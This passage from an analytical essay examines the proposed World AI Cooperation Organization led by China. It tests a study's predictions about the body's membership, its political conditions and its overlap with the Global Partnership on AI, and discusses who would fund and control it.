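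They also compare a statement of aims with negotiated texts, which tend to be more specific. They argue that the gap WAICO fills is the clearest explanation of why China is creating it, but the fact that an organisation would fill a gap is no better evidence of motive than the fact that it would serve a useful function. Development-minded governments faced the same gap for years without founding an organisation, so something else must explain why China acted in 2025.

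An earlier study, *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, covered more than a hundred institutions. Guey and colleagues report that it found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour. The last finding fits competitive regime creation better than the functional theory, although poor coordination in a new field could also explain it.

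Geith and colleagues show how crowded the field is, but they stopped collecting data before the newest bodies appeared. Guey and colleagues include those bodies and compare what they stand for, but their 15 cases are too few and too selectively chosen to show what is typical.

### Three predictions and the list of members

Guey and colleagues made three predictions about WAICO that others could check once it took shape. They expected its members to be mostly developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies, its founding rules to set no political conditions for membership, and its members to overlap little with those of the Global Partnership on AI.

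The first prediction was right. Of the 37 states that SESEC lists as having signed by the end of July, 16 are in Asia (where it places Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. None belongs to the OECD. But the prediction was fairly easy to get right, because Guey and colleagues already knew of reports about which regions the invited countries came from.

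The second also seems right. SESEC reports that any state can join WAICO. According to an article from Ludovika, Hungary's public-service university, statements about WAICO hardly mention human rights, which are central to the Council of Europe's AI convention and also on the UN Dialogue's agenda. China gives up little by opening membership to every state while its critics do not want to join. An application from a government that Beijing dislikes would be a better test of the rule.

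The third prediction is right overall. The Global Partnership had 44 members when it joined forces with the OECD in 2024, and only three of them, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July. If WAICO's 37 signatories had been chosen at random from UN members, about eight would have been Global Partnership members.

Of the Global Partnership's 44 members, none of the 38 OECD countries joined WAICO. The other six were Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore, and three of them did join. Those three had already accepted the Global Partnership's values, so they cannot have joined WAICO because a political test excluded them from the Partnership. Kenya is likewise a founding member of both WAICO and the network of institutes. Some developing countries seem to be joining bodies on both sides rather than choosing one.

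Their reasons probably differ. Ludovika attributes Serbia's decision to large Chinese investments in the country and its role in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. India stayed out, although it and China both belong to BRICS, a group of large developing countries. India's rivalry with China might explain why Brazil signed and India did not, but a need for AI technology does not.

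### Who pays and who decides

In June, Guey and colleagues named money and control as the main open questions about WAICO. By their scoring, the signed agreement would raise WAICO's number of formal features from one to at least three, because it now has a charter, a planned secretariat and a list of members. That would put it level with the UN panel and Dialogue, though the planned secretariat may not have staff for a long time.

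The voting rules will affect how much influence the other members have. If each of the 38 members had one vote and a simple majority were enough, 20 of them could adopt a decision that China opposed. If votes depended on contributions and China paid half the budget, the others could not pass a decision without its support. Even with equal votes, a country that pays most of the budget can threaten to withhold the money. It will also matter which activities have secure funding, as the IAEA's poorer members found with technical help.

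SESEC thinks WAICO may either become a forum for many views or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. WAICO's first technical projects should help show which is happening. The functional account will look stronger if members can choose among suppliers and get the training they asked for. If help depends on buying Chinese systems, WAICO will look more like a way to extend Chinese influence, though members might still gain from it.

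China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), making China the first country to do so. Three days later, its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still described WAICO as an organisation in preparation, as Yicai reported, and invited more countries to join.
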